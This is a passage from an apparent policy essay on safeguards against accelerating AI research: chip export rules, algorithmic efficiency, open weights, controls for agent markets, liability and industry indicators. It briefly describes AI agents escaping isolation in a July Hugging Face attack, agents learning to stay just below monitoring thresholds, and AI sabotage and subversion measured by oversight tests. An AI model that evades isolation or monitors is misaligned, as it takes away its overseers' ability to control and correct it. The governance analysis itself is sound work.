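The best-documented effects so far are on Moonshot, which was already short of chips before the rule. It stopped taking new subscribers in July because it could not keep up with demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, which was still legal (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). After the government announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips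 in an Indonesian data center (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Moonshot now expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

The dropped deal is good evidence that the rule has changed what Moonshot can buy. The forecast that the interval between its releases could double is weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources and describes a worst case. If every new Moonshot model started about two months behind the best closed models, as the latest one did, going from a release every six months to one a year would raise its average lag from five months to eight. The lag would reach fourteen months just before each new model.

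Chip limits work better alongside defenses against distillation. A lab short of chips has more reason to train on a rival's outputs, and Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could undercut the limits. The defenses seem to have some effect. One of The Business Times' sources says they are partly why Z.ai's next flagship model, due in November, is late.

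Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the rule to reduce Chinese access to chips in the short term but also to give China more reason to develop its own. If China succeeds, the United States won't control this second supply chain, and later American limits will have much less effect.

A Chinese lab could also evade the rule by renting through a company that hides its ownership, or by renting fewer than 750 chips in each of several data centers. Connecting those data centers for one training run might bring them under the rule, but someone would have to detect the connection.

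If a rule stops Chinese labs from renting chips, those chips become available to everyone else, including the leading American labs. The rule therefore shifts improvement towards the leading labs and may not slow the whole industry much. It could still support safeguards at those labs, which can wait longer before using a new model without losing their lead if their followers also slow down. But the rule doesn't require them to use the extra time for safety.

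### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

A limit on chips slows research on algorithms much less than it slows training. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations in two leading open models and estimated the computing power used to develop each. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if every researcher had been limited to eight H100 chips. He concluded that US export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

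That conclusion may be too strong. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so he left out failed attempts and most of the later tests of whether an idea holds up in large models. Those tests could matter a lot, since the largest past gains in efficiency seem to have depended on scale. The number of chips used to develop a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which is above the threshold in the new rule.

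Better algorithms also mean that any fixed number of chips can train a stronger model. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and a lab can get only 750. The lab needs algorithms that are about 13 times as efficient. If the computing power for a given result falls to a third each year, the lab gets there in

ln(10,000/750) / ln 3 ≈ 2.4 years

Barnett's 2026 paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The lab would need 2.4 years at the threefold rate and less than eight months at the 60-fold rate. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, the threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the 2.4 years would shrink to 1.2. Recursive improvement therefore weakens this safeguard at the same time as the safeguard becomes more important.

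This matters a great deal if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, but less if the aim is to keep a rival behind, because the leaders will have moved on by then. Z.ai may show how quickly a lab can adapt. It says a new design lets its latest 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters.

A lab can also get around a limit on training without better training algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, adapting an existing model, and letting a model work longer on each problem as ways to do this. An inspector might detect the last of these because it uses a lot of computing power when the model runs, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that efficiency gains would gradually hide this too.

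The most ambitious plan, an international agreement that Barnett describes, is meant to stop the erosion at its source. Countries would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or easier to train. No country has tried this. Governments might refuse to let rivals inspect military data centers, and smuggled chips would leave few records.

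The plan also depends on fairly few people being able to advance the most capable models, which is true today but may not last. Inspectors could in principle interview these people regularly, but they could not do this with AI agents. Barnett agrees that automated research would make such restrictions far less effective.

### Released models cannot be recalled

The weights (trained parameters) of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can find and delete every copy. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could recover if someone found a way to fool their monitoring of chips.

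He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could help substantially to build a dangerous successor, even if it could do little harm itself. Helping to build a successor is the danger most relevant to recursive improvement. A company that sells access to a research agent can see what customers do with it and cut them off, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights. Users can also change what a released model will do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of its initial training, so the developer's safety training may not last long after release.

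There are also strong reasons to publish model weights. The experiments on how models pass hidden traits to student models relied on open models from companies such as Alibaba and IBM. Outsiders could not have run them on a model available only through a chat window. Open weights also protect customers from a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws its product.

Open weights are also a partial check on concentrated power. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that if labs need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. Those people would have less power over everyone else if good models were freely available. This protection weakens as AI takes over research, because a lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same open model. Publishing the weights therefore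 doesn't give everyone equal access to the labor the model can do.

Developers could get some of the benefits of publishing a model's weights by instead letting outside researchers examine them on secure computers. This would allow much of the same scrutiny, but the developer would choose the researchers unless the law gave that choice to someone else, and customers would remain just as dependent on the developer.

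Another compromise is to make open releases wait until an equally capable closed model has been on sale for, say, half a year without serious harm. An open model is probably less worrying after such a record, though the record isn't proof, because the closed model's developer could block the worst requests. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so the closed models provide some warning, and the rule would add little delay while that gap lasts. It would be hard to apply to a company in another country.

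For most current models, the benefits of release seem greater than the risks. That changes if a model can do most of AI research by itself, because a mistaken release could speed up every later developer, including the least careful. Delaying release by a few months would do little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can undo.

US policy has moved away from controlling model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that tightened control of chips also removed the export classification for AI model weights. That classification came from a January 2025 rule that the government had decided not to enforce.

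### Rules for markets of agents

If general intelligence first appears in a combination of agents, controls on chips and individual models will not be enough. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes four layers of protection for that case.

Market design is the main layer. Agents would trade inside a controlled space with limited access to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each would have an unalterable record of its actions and a digital identity tied to a legal owner. Agents would also pay for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with near-copies of its existing text, which makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone.

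Agents could also be required to post a bond before taking on risky work. Suppose an agent's owner could gain $1,000 by cheating, and overseers would catch one case in ten. The bond, forfeited if the cheating were caught, would have to be about $10,000 for the expected loss to match the gain. A large company could afford this for thousands of agents, but a small one might not, so bonds could leave fewer companies in control of the market.

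The paper's circuit breakers resemble the halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. They would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking much of the computing power, or agents making new tools unusually quickly. The response could range from slowing certain agents to pausing everything nonessential. To prevent runaway improvement, the market could also separate agents that write code from those that hold data, limit a group's resources if its success rate jumped, and turn off self-modification tools.

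The other layers support the market. Before entering it, every agent would have to meet minimum standards, including a reliable way to stop both the agent and any work it has passed to other agents. Human overseers, assisted by AI, would watch for dangerous patterns and investigate failures. Outside the market, governments would set rules on liability, insurance and concentrated computing power.

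Almost none of this exists for AI agents beyond common communication standards and the small-team experiments with priority rules and leaders. Nobody has tested the full system, and by the paper's own account, many of its measures still need development.

The paper also describes several ways the system could fail. Each connection that lets an agent do useful work in the outside world is also a possible escape route. People who check important actions could face far more requests than they can read. Agents might learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so the paper recommends triggers that are secret and change over time. Careful agents may be slower and more expensive, which would put them at a disadvantage unless customers paid more for a safety certificate. Whoever runs the registry and the off switch could also abuse them.

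In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. Confining many companies' agents to a shared market would be harder.

A more basic problem is that companies do much of their research in private. If a lab's agents improve its next model on the lab's own machines, they may never enter a market, and circuit breakers would then not cover the fastest part of the loop. Circuit breakers are better suited to markets where agents from different companies buy services from one another. The communication standards already in use there would be a practical place to add identities and records.

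### Liability and incident reports along the supply chain

A product built on AI can involve a model developer, a company that adapted the model, a tool provider and the business that uses it. If the product causes harm, each can blame the others. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests treating a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which is liable as a single entity even if no employee is responsible for the whole decision.

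How a court divides damages affects who takes precautions. Suppose five companies contribute to a system that will cause $1 million of harm, and one of them could prevent it for $300,000. If each company pays a fifth of the damages, the one that could prevent the harm saves $100,000 by doing nothing. If the victims can collect the full amount from any of the five, every company has reason to check its partners and to agree in advance who will fix what. But victims will usually pursue the richest company, probably the model developer, which may then stop supplying small customers.

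Insurance could put a price on these risks. Insurers would charge more to cover agents with poor controls and refuse to cover the worst. This works best for common, moderate losses. Liability is least effective at deterring the most serious catastrophes, because insurers have little data on rare disasters and no company can pay for harm far greater than its own value.

Courts have begun to deal with the simpler cases, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI over hacking by its agents in July, which Johnson has also covered. One company ran all of those agents, so the case won't settle how to divide responsibility along a supply chain.

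Incident reports can reveal problems that no single company would recognize. Suppose a shared model causes one strange failure a year at each of 100 companies. Each company may dismiss its own case, but an office that received all 100 reports would notice that they involved the same model. The reports would need to name the model and its version, but a business that bought a finished product may not know either.

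The reporting duties in California and New York cover large developers but not the many companies that use their models. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes shared databases of incidents and weaknesses, open only to approved people and monitoring systems, because attackers would find them useful too. Companies would still have reason to report as little as possible, so the law might have to offer some protection to those that report early.

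### Indicators for the whole industry

Regulators can't respond to acceleration across the industry unless they can measure it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it, but only some of them would help detect such acceleration.

| Indicator | What it records | Use for detecting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | What AI can do alone | Early warning, but says little about actual use |
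| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Early warning, but expensive |
| Oversight drills | Share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | None; measures control |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | None; measures control |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed result | Measures the pace directly |
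| Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and gains from it | Weak, since people misjudge their own speed |
| AI in major decisions | AI's part in choices such as starting a training run | Indirect |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Indirect |
| Defects in AI's work | Errors found, and how long they took to find | None; measures control |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | None; measures control |
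| Research staff | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Helps to separate AI's effect from extra staff |
| Uses of computing power | Amounts for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Good sign of automated research |
| Computing's share of research spending | Spending on computing compared with people | Useful but ambiguous |
| AI permissions | What AI may do without approval | Indirect |

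Computing efficiency comes closest to measuring acceleration itself, but regulators would have to combine it with figures on staff and computing power to identify the cause. For example, the computing power needed for a fixed result might begin to fall tenfold a year instead of threefold. AI would be the likely cause if labs had hired few new researchers and were using much more of their computing power for internal agents, but it might not be if staff and experiments had also grown much faster than before.

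Labs can easily report their spending, but changes in it are easy to misread. A lab that spends $2 billion on computing and $1 billion on people devotes 67% of that total to computing. If it spends $6 billion and $1.5 billion the next year, the share rises to 80%, but the reason could be automated research, a larger training run or more expensive chips.

Chan and colleagues mention the economist Philip Trammell's proposal for a broader version that counts human labor anywhere in the supply chain. If 60% of the lab's spending on computing ultimately went to people at chip makers, power companies and their suppliers, only about a third of its research budget would be free of human labor. This version suits distributed improvement especially well because it would show whether the whole loop was becoming independent of people, but it would be much harder to calculate.

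Labs have already published some of these figures, but each company uses its own definitions, so the results can't be added up. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, perhaps as industry totals. They suggest starting with AI's part in major decisions, subversion incidents, how computing power is used, and computing's share of spending. Computing efficiency should be added, because none of these four metrics tracks how fast AI is improving.

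Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets but could hide where the acceleration is. The total would rise by 20% if one of five equal labs doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, or if all five sped up by 20%. These cases call for different safeguards, so regulators would need each company's figures even if they published only the total.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 14 indicators describe automation that has already happened. The indicators could also miss a turning point. If labs had automated nearly everything except the choice of research direction, progress could jump when AI took over that last task, even though the indicators would hardly change. Companies would supply most of the data and might understate automation to avoid regulation.

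The larger gap for distributed improvement is that the indicators cover only AI developers. If AI doubled the pace of chip design, the speedup would appear in these figures only once labs could buy better chips. Asking the main chip designers for the same information on staff, AI use and spending would be a sensible first extension, because there are few of them.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

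Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit output or delay products, because customers then pay more and wait longer. If the leading labs agreed not to use or release a new model for 90 days, the agreement could look like a cartel even if the reason was safety.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled against it because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. AI labs might persuade a court that a narrow safety agreement is different, but their lawyers could not promise that.

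A law requiring the same wait would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American companies can also generally lobby for such a law together. This is another reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement, though Congress would decide the timing.

Sharing information about jailbreaks or failures carries less risk than sharing figures on salaries, computing budgets or release dates, which rivals could use to coordinate pay or prices. An independent body could collect those figures and give each company only the totals. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, but a broad exemption would help the current leaders keep others out. Such an exemption would conflict with another proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*, to tax or inspect anyone who gathers too much computing power.

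### Safeguards by place

The table includes the safeguards at the leading labs, since those still fit part of the problem.

| Where improvement happens | Safeguards that fit | What they can observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | In use: tests of ability and alignment, monitoring. Proposed: a wait before it helps to build its successor | What the model can do and how it behaves in tests | Groups of agents, changes that users make later, gains from many models working together |
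| One lab | In use: research thresholds, outside assessments, incident reports. Proposed: speed limits set by law | The lab's pace, its internal models and how it uses AI | Suppliers, customers and rivals, including those that copy its models |
| The AI industry | In use: chip and cloud controls. Proposed: delayed release of weights, agent identities and bonds, shared incident databases, common indicators | Chip sales, large clusters and, if companies report honestly, the industry's overall pace | Efficient training on few chips, downloaded models, hidden owners, private research |
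| The wider economy | In use: general liability and competition law. Proposed: liability rules for groups of agents, insurance requirements, indicators of human influence | Harm that victims can prove, market power, changes in wages and spending | Harm without a clear victim, catastrophes too large to compensate, gradual loss of control |
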